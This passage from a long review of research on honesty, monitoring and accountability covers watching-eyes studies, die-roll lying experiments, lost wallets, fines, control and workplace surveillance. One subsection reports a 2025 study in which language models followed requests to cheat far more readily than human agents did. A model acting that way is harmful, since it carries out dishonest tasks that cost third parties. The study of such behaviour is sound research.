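The bicycle study has the reverse problem. If a thief moves from a rack with a sign to one without, the comparison counts the same theft twice, as a fall at the first rack and a rise at the second. That helps explain why the study seems to show a 77% reduction relative to the control racks, although the total number of thefts barely changed.

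Dear and colleagues found no sign that journals had selectively published positive results, but their checks are not very reassuring. One gave a correlation of −0.99 between eyes and antisocial behaviour, which would mean that eyes almost completely determine whether people misbehave. This can't be right, because several of the experiments found no effect. Their table of results also contains probabilities greater than 1. These errors don't affect the main estimate, which follows from the counts.

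Another check concluded that the eight individually significant experiments were unlikely to be products of selective reporting. One of them, the engine experiment, had an effect opposite to the one the theory predicts. Four of the seven that supported the theory came from the Newcastle University group that had also run the coffee-room experiment. That is no reason to distrust the group's data, but independent teams have had less success.

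A comparison with real cameras also suggests that the 35% estimate is too high. Dear and colleagues mention reviews which found that CCTV reduces crime by only 16%. Unlike pictures, cameras can lead to an arrest, so it would be very strange if pictures worked twice as well. A more likely explanation for the gap is that the estimate is inflated and that the experiments on eyes mostly concerned minor acts such as littering, which people give up more easily than theft. Dear and colleagues warn that early studies in a new area often exaggerate effects and that it would be premature to rely heavily on their own findings.

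Their distinction between bad behaviour and generosity may still have some merit. In a thesis on online behaviour, Jenner (2022) found no conclusive effect of eyes on generosity but some evidence that they discouraged antisocial acts. A picture of eyes may well make a few more people clear up their litter, but the evidence doesn't show that it would stop someone who had decided to cheat.

### Were the failed replications fair tests?

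In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), Nettle replied to authors who had cited the coffee-room study as a psychological finding that failed to replicate. He objected that most of the failures came from a different kind of experiment. The coffee-room claim was about everyday situations in which people do not know they are in an experiment, few real people are around, and most people would not otherwise do the right thing.

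Participants in a laboratory know that a researcher will see the results, even if the researcher can't connect a decision to a name. If they already feel watched, a picture of eyes adds little. They also tend to behave well from the start. Nettle argues that, for these reasons, a dictator-game experiment that finds no effect is weak evidence about an honesty box. Northover and colleagues' analysis did not include the coffee-room study or any similar field experiments.

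Some evidence supports him. The students in Rotella and colleagues' control group reported feeling somewhat observed, and most people in their private groups shared the money equally. In any laboratory, the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being studied, could hide a smaller effect of pictures of eyes.

But the same reasoning counts against the original evidence, because if laboratory conditions leave little room for the effect, Haley and Fessler should not have found such a large one. Nettle accepts that the early laboratory results have not reliably replicated. In defending the coffee-room result, he therefore largely gives up the experiment that inspired it, and the claim that pictures of eyes change behaviour outside the laboratory has to rest on field evidence alone.

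That evidence is mixed. Nettle cites successful field studies by his group's students, an experiment on charitable giving in a Japanese tavern, and the campaign against dog fouling. He says he knows of no failed replication that met all his conditions, but that he has not followed the debate closely. Five years earlier, Lennon and colleagues had published their failed experiment on charitable giving, which closely resembled the supermarket study that had found a 48% increase.

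The people who found the lost letters also did not know they were in an experiment, and they were often alone when they decided what to do. But Manesi and Pollet note that returning a letter takes some effort and brings no obvious benefit, so a subtle cue may be too weak to affect it. If most people return letters anyway, the experiments also do not meet Nettle's condition that good behaviour should be uncommon.

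A 2015 field experiment by Brudermann and colleagues on honesty boxes for newspapers is perhaps the closest parallel to the coffee room. People took a paper from an unattended stand and decided whether to pay. Dear and colleagues list this among the studies that found no consistent effect of eyes.

Nettle is right that nobody seems to have repeated the coffee-room experiment exactly, so it is wrong to say that direct replications have refuted it. But it is a single small experiment, and its effect was far larger than later studies would suggest. A good test would put pictures of eyes in a random half of many coffee rooms and measure how many people paid and how much they left. Until someone runs that test, the best guess is that the pictures have a small effect in some everyday settings and that the threefold increase in payments was mostly luck.

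### Real observers

None of this casts much doubt on the effect of real observers. Lv and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies on observability in general (Bradley and colleagues, 2018) as evidence that people are more generous and cooperative when others can see what they do. In an experiment by Izuma and colleagues, from which the 2025 study took its charity game, people donated significantly more when an observer was present.

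The effect is larger when the observers can respond. Rotella and colleagues report meta-analytic estimates for economic games in which other people observed the participants. The correlation between observation and generosity was 0.25 when participants expected their behaviour to affect how others would treat them later in the experiment, and 0.12 when they did not. With groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to differences of about 0.5 and 0.25 standard deviations. The smaller difference is about twice Wang and colleagues' estimate for pictures of eyes, and the larger is more than four times that estimate.

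These figures also help explain Rotella and colleagues' result with the public board. The other students could see what each person had given but could not reward or punish anyone, so only a small effect was likely. The researchers estimated the difference between the public and control groups at 0.17 standard deviations, in the expected direction. That is not far from the 0.25 that the meta-analysis implies, and their experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

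## How honest are people when they are sure no one can know?

In most of those experiments, a researcher could still look up what each participant had chosen. Studying what people do when nobody can find out means measuring dishonesty without being able to tell whether any particular person lied. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) did this with an ordinary die, and dozens of teams have since copied the method.

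### Counting lies without catching liars

Students in Zurich who had just finished another experiment received a die and on-screen instructions. They would be paid extra for filling in a questionnaire, and the amount would depend on their first roll. A roll of one to five paid that number of Swiss francs (each worth about 80 US cents), and a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room. The instructions told students to roll several more times to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing on the desk didn't reveal the first roll. Each student then typed in a number for the first roll and was paid accordingly.

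Any single claim of five francs may be true. But a fair die produces each payoff about a sixth of the time, so a group that claims five francs much more often than that must include liars.

Suppose 60 people roll, so that each payoff should come up about ten times. Four of them report a payoff of zero and 20 report five francs. If nobody lies to lose money, the four who reported zero told the truth. About ten people should have rolled a six, so roughly 40% of those people were honest when honesty cost them the most. The die picks them at random, so about 40% of the whole group (24 people) would probably have done the same. Of the 20 top claims, about ten should be true. The other ten came from the 50 people who rolled something else, which is one in five, so at most a fifth of the group (12 people) would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. The remaining 24 lie after some rolls only, or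 claim less than they could. If *r*₀ and *r*₅ are the shares who report zero and five francs, then

$$\text{honest} \approx 6\,r_0 \qquad\qquad \text{full liars} \le \tfrac{6}{5}\left(r_5 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)$$

The 389 students who took part for the first time in the standard version reported these payoffs:

| Payoff in francs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reports | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
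| Share if all were honest | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

By the formulas, about 39% of the students were honest and at most 22% were full liars. Reports of four francs were also far more common than honest reporting would produce, so some students lied without claiming the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi call this partial lying.

The 39% estimate of honesty depends on a small number of people. Only 25 students reported zero, when about 65 should have rolled a six. That gap is much too large to be luck, but the estimate's margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way.

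Some people might claim less than the maximum because they don't want to look greedy. To check, the researchers let 34 other students choose a payment between zero and five francs, with no die roll to lie about. Twenty-nine took all five, so modesty explains only a little of the restraint in the main experiment.

Students may also have worried about being suspected of lying, since in the standard version the experimenter could see who had claimed five francs. In a stricter version, students took their coins from an envelope, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it in a box by the door, so nobody could tell who had taken what. Of these students, 33% took the full amount, compared with 29% of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

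Experience had a much clearer effect. Among the 111 students who took part twice, in separate sessions, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. For the second session, the formulas give 27% honest people and up to 42% full liars. Perhaps these students had learned that nothing happens to people who claim a lot. If so, people who are told that no one can know do not necessarily believe it, and experiments with newcomers overstate how honest unwatched people would be once they had experience.

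### The pooled results

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. They put the results on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group of full liars would earn. The average was 0.234, so people passed up about three-quarters of the extra money they could have made by lying. With a die that pays $1 to $6, that is equivalent to earning about $4.09 on average, compared with $3.50 for honest people and $6 for full liars.

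We can't tell from this average how many people lied. It would be the same if 23% always claimed the maximum and everyone else was honest, or if nearly everyone exaggerated a little.

Across the 90 studies, people who reported many times claimed less on average, the opposite of what happened in Zurich. This is probably because a run of lucky rolls looks suspicious. A single top roll doesn't show that someone lied, but an honest person has only a 1 in 7,776 chance of rolling five in a row. The Zurich students reported a single roll each time and came back on another day, so lying the second time was about as easy to deny as lying the first time.

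*The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, included two further tasks. In the matrix task, people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten and report how many they found. In the sender–receiver game, one player knows which of two options is better for the other player and can send a true or false message about it.

| Task | Share of the dishonest gain taken | Share of people who lied |
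|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 31% | 30% |
| Die roll | 30% | 52% at most |
| Matrix task | 17% | 48% |
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |

These figures are less reliable than they look. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, points out that 48 of the 163 coin-toss results come from one paper, in which people in 16 countries could lie to win a Lindt chocolate. Only 18% did, perhaps because the rest didn't much want the chocolate. Counting that paper once would raise the coin-toss figure from 30% to 35%. In another study, coded as "everybody lied", nobody reported the lowest outcome, but only about four people should have seen it. The meta-analysts corrected two errors and left out the smallest samples, which gave 30% for coins and 50% for dice. The broader objection still stands, because an average over nuns, students and people offered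 chocolate describes the experiments that researchers happened to run, and there is no general rate of lying for it to estimate.

Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in almost every measure. The evidence still supports a fairly modest conclusion that, with a few dollars at stake and no chance of being caught, a large minority of people lie, perhaps half in some tasks, and many of the liars take less than they could.

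Several well-known findings about honesty have been retracted or have failed to replicate. In 2021 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a paper reporting that people are more truthful if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Data Colada had shown that data from one of the paper's experiments were fabricated. *Psychological Science* retracted two more papers on dishonesty in 2023, one of which had claimed that cheating makes people more creative. The paper that introduced the matrix task in 2008 also reported that people stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but a replication in many laboratories, published in 2018, found no such effect. The die-roll results are better supported, because many independent teams have obtained them and Abeler and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from 54 of the studies.

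### Being honest and being seen as honest

A person who could safely lie and doesn't may dislike lying, or may dislike the thought that somebody suspects a lie.

Abeler and colleagues tried to separate the two with 288 students in Nottingham, who each drew a number from one to ten and were supposed to receive that many pounds. In one group, students drew a paper chip from an envelope in private and wrote down the number. In the other, a computer drew and recorded the number, and students took their own payment from an envelope of ten coins. These students had chosen their own seats and left without meeting the experimenter, who could later tell, for example, that someone at a certain desk had drawn a three and taken ten pounds, but not who.

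Students in the second group claimed considerably less. Nobody could punish or even identify them, so it seems they held back simply because someone would be able to see the lie. By comparison, pictures of eyes hardly affected lying for money. The two groups also differed in other ways, though. Taking coins out of an envelope may feel more like theft than writing down a number, which could explain some of the gap.

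Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) also compared draws that the experimenter could check with draws that nobody else could. They found less lying when the draw was visible and more partial lying when it was hidden. An experimenter who knows the true number can detect a small lie as easily as a big one, so a liar may as well claim the maximum. When the draw is hidden, a claim of eight arouses less suspicion than a claim of ten, so people who lie partially seem to be protecting their reputation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because about 40% of the liars in Nottingham stopped short of the maximum even when the computer had recorded their draw. They may have been limiting the lie for their own sake.

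People also lie more when the lie is plausible. In another experiment by Abeler and colleagues, students drew a chip worth either £4 or £10. When only 10% of the chips were worth £10, an estimated 39% of the students who drew £4 claimed £10. When 60% of the chips were worth £10, the figure was 67%. The size of the lie and the gain from it were £6 in both cases, so a simple dislike of lying can't explain the difference. But a claim of £10 no longer looked odd when most chips were worth that much. Results from the matrix task fit this pattern too. Hardly anyone can solve all the matrices in the time allowed, and liars exaggerate much less there than liars with dice.

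Students' beliefs about what others would do mattered less. The researchers led one group to expect that 62% of participants would claim £10 and another to expect 41%, but the first group was no more likely to claim it.

Abeler and colleagues combine the two motives in a formula. With a die that pays $1 to $6, the value to a person of making report *r* is

$$r - c\,[\text{if } r \text{ is a lie}] - \theta\,\Lambda(r)$$

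Here *c* is how much a person minds telling any lie, *θ* is how much they mind being taken for a liar, and Λ(*r*) is the share of people reporting *r* who are lying. The researchers set *c* at 3 for everyone and spread *θ* evenly between 0 and 12. When everyone responds to everyone else's likely suspicions, 37% of the people who report a six are lying, and so are 15% of those who report a five.

Someone who rolls a one can gain $5 by claiming a six. Subtracting the $3 inner cost of the lie leaves $2, minus 0.37*θ* for suspicion. Claiming a five leaves $1, minus 0.15*θ*. People with a *θ* below about 4.5 do best by claiming a six, those between 4.5 and 6.7 by claiming a five, and those above 6.7 by telling the truth. So of the people who roll a one, 38% lie fully, 18% lie partially and 44% are honest. Someone who rolls a three never lies, because they can gain at most $3, which the inner cost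 cancels. The predicted distribution of reports is close to the one in the pooled data.

Setting *θ* to zero, as though nobody cared about suspicion, shows what the model implies about people who are certain that no one will ever suspect them. Everyone who rolls a one or a two then claims a six. The share of the whole group that lies rises from 13% to 33%, and the share reporting a six rises from 27% to 50%.

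The Zurich envelope experiment roughly tests that prediction, and the results fit it poorly. Hiding who took what should have removed most of the reason to fear suspicion, yet the share who took the maximum rose by only 4 percentage points. Given the size of the groups, the true change could have been anything from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 14, but the model predicts a rise of about 23. Perhaps the students didn't trust the procedure. Or perhaps they held back partly so they could keep thinking of themselves as honest and not greedy, which is easier after claiming four francs than five. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi favour this second explanation, which implies that people would still hold back with nobody watching.

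### Getting a machine to cheat

If self-image restrains people, they should cheat more when they can profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* by having people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid.

According to the abstract of the preprint *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people requested more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine what to do. They could instead give it examples to learn from (supervised learning), or set a general goal and leave it to find the means. The increase also occurred when people had to delegate, so it can't have come only from dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

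This fits the idea that people feel bad about lying, since a vague instruction lets them tell themselves that they never asked for a lie. It also suggests that the act of lying bothers them more than the dishonest money does.

Köbis and colleagues then had people write plain-language instructions, some for large language models and some for human agents. People did not always ask the machines for more cheating than they asked of humans, but the machines were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A human agent who refuses to lie is a check on the person giving the orders, even if nobody is monitoring either of them.

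### Lost wallets and unpaid newspapers

Rolling dice for a researcher is unlike most everyday situations, but Abeler and colleagues cite several studies in which people who claimed more in these tasks also cheated more elsewhere, for example at school. Comparisons between countries are less consistent. Gerlach and colleagues mention one large study in which a country's level of corruption predicted how its citizens reported die rolls, and another in which it did not predict how they reported coin tosses.

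*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment outside the laboratory. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*, an assistant would walk into a bank, theatre, hotel, police station or similar place, tell an employee they had found the wallet in the street, ask the employee to take care of it, and hurry off. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee contacted the owner.

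Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with a modest sum, according to Silicon Canals. The sum was worth about $13. An outside researcher told Scientific American that the pattern held in 38 of the 40 countries. Neither ordinary people nor professional economists had predicted it. In Becker's model, people have more reason to keep a wallet when it holds more money.

In some countries the researchers also varied whether the wallet contained a key, which is worthless to anyone except the owner. Employees were more likely to write to the owner when it did, according to PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*. So part of the motive was concern for the owner. That concern may also explain part of the effect of money, because someone who has lost cash has lost more. Keeping a wallet may also feel like stealing if it has money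 in it, but only like neglect if it's empty.

The experiment is a poor guide to what people do when no one can know. The employee was at work, and at least one other person knew who had the wallet, whereas people in a 1948 study were alone when they found wallets. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, adds that the assistant who handed over the wallet had apparently just decided not to keep the money, which may have prompted the employee to be honest too. The experiment also mainly measured whether the employee emailed the owner, and an employee could do that and then return the wallet without the cash. An employee who never wrote may have been busy or forgetful, which would help explain why so many empty wallets went unreported.

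Unattended newspaper boxes come closer to real privacy, and people behave worse there. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe a field study by Pruckner and Sausgruber in which more than 30% of customers paid something, but the average payment was only a third of the price. This may be partly because a customer can take a paper without saying anything false, whereas a student in a die-roll experiment has to type in a number. Much real misconduct consists of omission or vagueness, such as not mentioning a cash job to the tax authority, and Abeler and colleagues acknowledge that the die-roll task leaves no room for either.

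On the other hand, Gerlach and colleagues found less lying in field experiments, where 26% of people lied, than in laboratories, where 49% did. Part of the gap arises because researchers used different tasks in the two settings, but a difference of about 15 percentage points remained after adjustment for that and other factors. Whether people are more honest outside a laboratory evidently depends on what they have to do in order to cheat.

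### Small stakes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns small sums. The largest possible gain in the pooled die-roll studies was about $50. Within that range, Abeler and colleagues found that the amount hardly mattered. An extra dollar at stake changed the average on their scale by −0.005 when compared between studies and by +0.003 when compared within a study. They conclude that even larger incentives are unlikely to make everyone lie as much as they could.

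That goes further than the data allow. Taken literally, the second estimate implies that everyone would lie fully at stakes of around $260, and the first implies that people would become completely honest at around $50. Neither is believable, and we can't infer from these numbers what people would do for $10,000.

The effect of stakes may also depend on how sure people are that no one can know. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, offered people $1, $5, $20 or $50 for reporting a five on a private die roll, and larger prizes did not lead to more lying. In a second version, people thought of a number before rolling and then reported whether the die had matched it, so no camera or trick die could have exposed them. This time, people lied more when the prize was larger. It seems that some participants in the first version still slightly feared exposure, and that this fear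 hid the effect of money.

We also can't learn much from these experiments about how people behave when they have power. A student who claims two francs too many takes them from a research budget and harms nobody in particular. An official, a fund manager or a systems administrator may be able to take far more, at the expense of people who can't protect themselves, and may have months to find an excuse for it. The tax and road-building studies involve larger sums, but the people in them always ran some risk of detection.

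Finally, researchers usually choose who gets the chance to cheat, but in ordinary life people can seek it out. In a German experiment that Joe and colleagues discuss, students could roll a die in front of the experimenter and win two euros if a certain number came up, or roll in private and win one euro if they said it had. An honest student should prefer the first game, which offers the same chance of winning and twice the prize. But 47% chose to roll in private, and nearly all of them claimed to have won. If people choose jobs in the same way, those in poorly monitored jobs may be considerably less honest than the average student in a die-rolling experiment.

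## Which kinds of accountability work, and when does monitoring backfire?

Most people in the die-roll experiments were at least partly honest even though nobody could check their answers. An employer or tax authority that introduces a check is therefore usually checking people who already restrain themselves to some degree, and the check can weaken that restraint as well as add to it.

### Whom people answer to, and for what

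Accountability doesn't reliably improve people's decisions. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments in which some participants expected to justify their judgements and others did not, to learn when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also value accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people decided than about the outcome.

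People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it instead of thinking the question through. In an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, participants who expected to explain their political opinions to a liberal gave more liberal answers, and those who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones. Participants who knew nothing about the audience considered more sides of the question. But if they had already committed to an opinion, they mostly looked for ways to defend it.

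Professionals do this too. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, at the expense of the most accurate. Similarly, an employee who knows that the boss wants a deal to go through may understate its risks in the risk assessment.

An audience that knows little is easy to satisfy. A manager who doesn't know what hotels cost will approve an inflated expense claim if the receipts are neat. People who think the audience has no right to ask may resent the question and disclose as little as possible.

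Holding people accountable only for results can also make them defend a bad decision. In an experiment by Simonson and Staw, business students put money into a product that then did badly, and had to decide how much more to spend on it. Those who expected to answer for how they made the decision put less into the failing product than those who expected to answer for the result.

These experiments mostly measured errors of judgement, not misconduct. Someone who means to steal may think more carefully under questioning and steal more cleverly. The conditions probably matter most for misconduct that people have partly convinced themselves is justified, because a well-informed questioner can show why their excuse is wrong.

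### Power over other people's money

Suppose a fund manager keeps 10% of any gain and bears none of the losses. A safe investment gains 5 for certain, so the manager gets 0.5. A gamble has an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 60. It loses 10 on average, but the manager gets 4 half the time, or 2 on average. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that the person who chooses the risk doesn't bear its cost. A board that looks only at results will congratulate the manager after half of these gambles. It would learn of the bad bet, whether it won or lost, if it asked how the manager decided.

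*Masters of the Universe* (Pitesa and Thau, 2013) tested how power affects decisions about investing other people's money. Its three studies used different tasks, samples and ways of varying power and accountability. Power made people more self-serving, but only when they did not have to answer for how they made their decisions. Having to answer for this reduced both self-serving decisions and the harmful effect of power.

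No independent team seems to have published a direct replication, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result. Power in an experiment is also brief and limited. A chief executive may be able to choose the board, set its agenda and decide what it reads, while participants in an experiment have much less room to avoid the experimenter's questions. The studies support the idea that powerful people need to explain their reasoning to someone, but they don't show whether powerful people would accept that requirement.

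### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can remove a restraint that was already working. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait if they were late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they dropped the fine without explanation.

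Late pick-ups per centre per week, averaged from the study's figures:

| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

With about 34 children per centre, lateness rose from roughly one pick-up in twenty to one in nine. Only the consequence of being late had changed. The chance of detection was the same, since teachers had always seen who was late and commonly wrote down the names.

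Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not mention lateness, so a parent might have feared that the centre would eventually exclude the child. Once the fine was announced, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to the market price of the extra care. On this account, the parents behaved as Becker would predict, because the penalty they expected had fallen.

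The better-known explanation is crowding out, in which an outside incentive displaces a person's own reasons for behaving well. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now think of the extra time as something they had bought. Both explanations fit the fact that lateness stayed high after the fine ended. Whether parents had learned that the centre was lenient or had stopped thinking of punctuality as a duty, removing the fine would not reverse the change.

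In the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, by contrast, late pick-ups fell after the town began fining late parents at its 32 children's leisure centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports a drop of about 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents, and it justified the fine by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort.

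All the French centres introduced the fine at once, so lateness might have fallen for another reason, and nobody can say which feature of the scheme mattered. Lateness was also rare to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups. Still, both explanations would predict the contrast with Haifa. The threat of exclusion meant parents could not treat the fine as the worst outcome, and the mention of inconvenience to staff reminded them of the moral reason to be on time.

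When researchers described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey, the respondents said a fine would make them more punctual. These predictions are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behavior, but the Haifa study was small, and expecting most fines to backfire would be a mistake.

### Does control offend people?

The Haifa study changed the penalty but not the monitoring, while Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) tested whether control itself reduces goodwill. One player, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. Agents gave an average of 17.5 points when the principal imposed a minimum of 10, and 23 when left free.

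Requiring a minimum contribution forces selfish agents to give more, but generous ones may take it as a sign of distrust and give less, so the same rule can raise total giving in one group and lower it in another. Suppose that without a minimum, six of ten agents would give nothing and the other four would give 40 points each. A minimum of 10 gets 60 points from the selfish six. If all four generous agents take offence and each give 20 less, the loss is 80 points and total giving falls. If only two of them do, the loss is 40 and total giving rises.

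In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the experiment four times with 476 students. Some agents responded to control by giving less, but usually not by enough to cancel its benefits. The students also answered a questionnaire about how motivated they would be in imaginary jobs, and their answers suggested that control did as much damage as in the original study. In a further experiment, 228 people received a flat fee, so generosity cost them nothing, and the harm from control clearly outweighed the benefit. People seem more willing to punish a distrustful boss when it costs them nothing, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys on workplace monitoring.

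Results from later experiments are also more favourable to control than the original's. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found that control worked better online than in the laboratory, and that principals earned most by choosing the strictest level, which they often did. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) gave 244 people the tedious task of positioning sliders on a screen. Under control, they earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number correctly. They worked harder when a human principal had imposed the minimum, and even a high minimum did no damage. They did not work harder when an algorithm had imposed it.

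In a later game, however, people whom a human principal had controlled were less likely to trust that principal with any of their money. The comparison with the algorithm is also imperfect, because the algorithm imposed control at random, while human principals could choose when to use it.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also review earlier work that helps explain who reacts badly to monitoring. Workers who were motivated from the start reduced their effort the most. In an experiment by Schnedler and Vadovic, this negative reaction disappeared when people considered the control legitimate, which fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. Workers also tended to improve at whatever the employer measured and get worse at the rest of their work, much as Indonesian officials hired more relatives when auditors were watching the accounts.

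Most of these experiments measure effort or generosity beyond what anyone could demand, so an agent who gives 10 points instead of 40 has broken no rule. Control may therefore reduce both goodwill and misconduct, and a study that measures only one will give a misleading picture of the other.

### Surveillance and responsibility

Some research finds more rule-breaking under surveillance. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed over 100 American employees. Monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. But employers may monitor people because they break rules, so the survey can't show whether monitoring caused the rule-breaking.

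Thiel and colleagues then told half of another group of 200 employees that they would be under electronic surveillance, and gave all 200 a series of tasks and a chance to cheat. The monitored employees cheated more and were more likely to say that the authority in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The researchers conclude that monitoring can weaken people's sense of responsibility for their own conduct. Monitored participants cheated less if the administrator had treated them respectfully and they had received the promised reward.

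This is almost the opposite of what the restaurant study found, which Thiel and colleagues mention as a case where monitoring worked. They suggest that monitoring deters when it targets a specific act and leads to an immediate response, and that elsewhere employers have to rely on conscience. That seems reasonable, since a waiter whose manager received a weekly list of suspicious bills had a clear reason to stop, while a general announcement of surveillance may irritate people without convincing them that anyone will notice a particular lie. The experiment did not test this difference directly, and behavior in a single session is weak evidence of how people act over years in a job.

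*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples of workers and experimental participants. Electronic monitoring had practically no correlation with performance (−0.01). It correlated weakly with higher stress (0.11), lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and more counterproductive behaviour (0.09), which ranges from slacking to mistreating colleagues.

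A correlation of 0.09 is tiny. If half of a workforce were monitored and half of all workers counted as badly behaved, it would mean that about 54.5% of monitored workers behaved badly, compared with 45.5% of the others. Some of that gap may arise because employers watch troublesome workers more closely. The result is a good reason to doubt that monitoring software generally improves conduct, but poor evidence that it generally makes conduct worse. The correlation also averages over many kinds of behaviour, so theft could fall while slacking rose.

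How employers monitor seems to matter more for attitudes than for results. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers felt more positive about monitoring that was open and less invasive. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, three recent meta-analyses, including this one, found no consistent benefit for performance, although few of the underlying studies followed workers over time.

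### When superiors undo the monitoring

Even effective monitoring can fail if the people who should act on the results don't want to. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an experiment in Rajasthan by Seva Mandir, the charity that gave cameras to teachers. It monitored government nurses, who were often absent from their clinics, by having them record their presence with machines that stamped the date and time. The charity passed the records to the district health administration, which had agreed to cut the pay of the worst absentees.

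Attendance rose sharply at first, but the administration then let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which official duties supposedly kept them away from the clinic. Eighteen months after it began, the programme no longer had any effect.

The nurses evidently responded to the threat while it was real. The main difference from the teachers was that Seva Mandir itself controlled the teachers' pay, whereas the nurses' superiors could excuse their absences. Even certain detection deters little if a superior excuses the absence. Few patients were likely to object, because many preferred private healers.

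Dhaliwal and Hanna's *The Devil Is in the Details* found that electronic monitoring raised medical staff attendance by 15% in the Indian state of Karnataka. Yet officials at every level were reluctant to use the data to enforce the rules because they feared conflict with the staff. So monitoring can have some effect without much punishment, but an organisation with good records of misconduct may still choose to ignore them.

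### After the monitoring ends

If monitoring has improved conduct, what happens when it stops should depend on how it worked.

| How monitoring affected people | Misconduct after it stops | Who changes |
|---|---|---|
| It created a habit | Stays low, even when people know the risk has gone | Hardly anyone |
| It made them afraid | Returns to its old level as people notice that the risk has gone | People whom the monitoring had deterred |
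| It crowded out their own motives | Rises above its old level and stays there | Mainly people who had behaved well without it |

Studies of taxpayers after an audit provide some of the best evidence, although ordinary enforcement continues, so the risk of being caught never falls to zero. The Danes SKAT had audited declared more income the following year. Advani, Elming and Shaw followed people for longer in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, using a British programme that randomly audited more than 53,000 returns. Audited people reported more tax for at least five years, and the extra revenue was one and a half times what the audits themselves had raised.

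Advani and colleagues suggest that people keep complying after a tax audit because they remain easier to check, which is a better explanation than habit. Only people whom the auditors had caught in an error changed what they reported, and the effect faded faster for kinds of income that vary a lot from year to year. If an auditor discovers a rented flat, the tax authority will expect rent next year too, so the taxpayer can't safely leave it out, whether or not the audit made them more honest.

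Beer, Kasper and colleagues studied about 7,500 self-employed Americans in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?* and found that audits backfired for some of them. Those whose audits led to no extra tax reported about 15% less income the next year than they would have without an audit, while those who had to pay more tax reported an estimated 64% more.

Crowding out could explain the drop, if honest people resented the suspicion and stopped making an effort. A loss of fear could also explain it, since someone whose undeclared cash escaped the auditor has learned that audits miss things and may expect to be left alone for a while. The IRS didn't choose these people at random, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers could predict what each would have reported without an audit. The British study, which used random audits, found no change among people who had made no errors,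 so the drop is less certain than the lasting increase.

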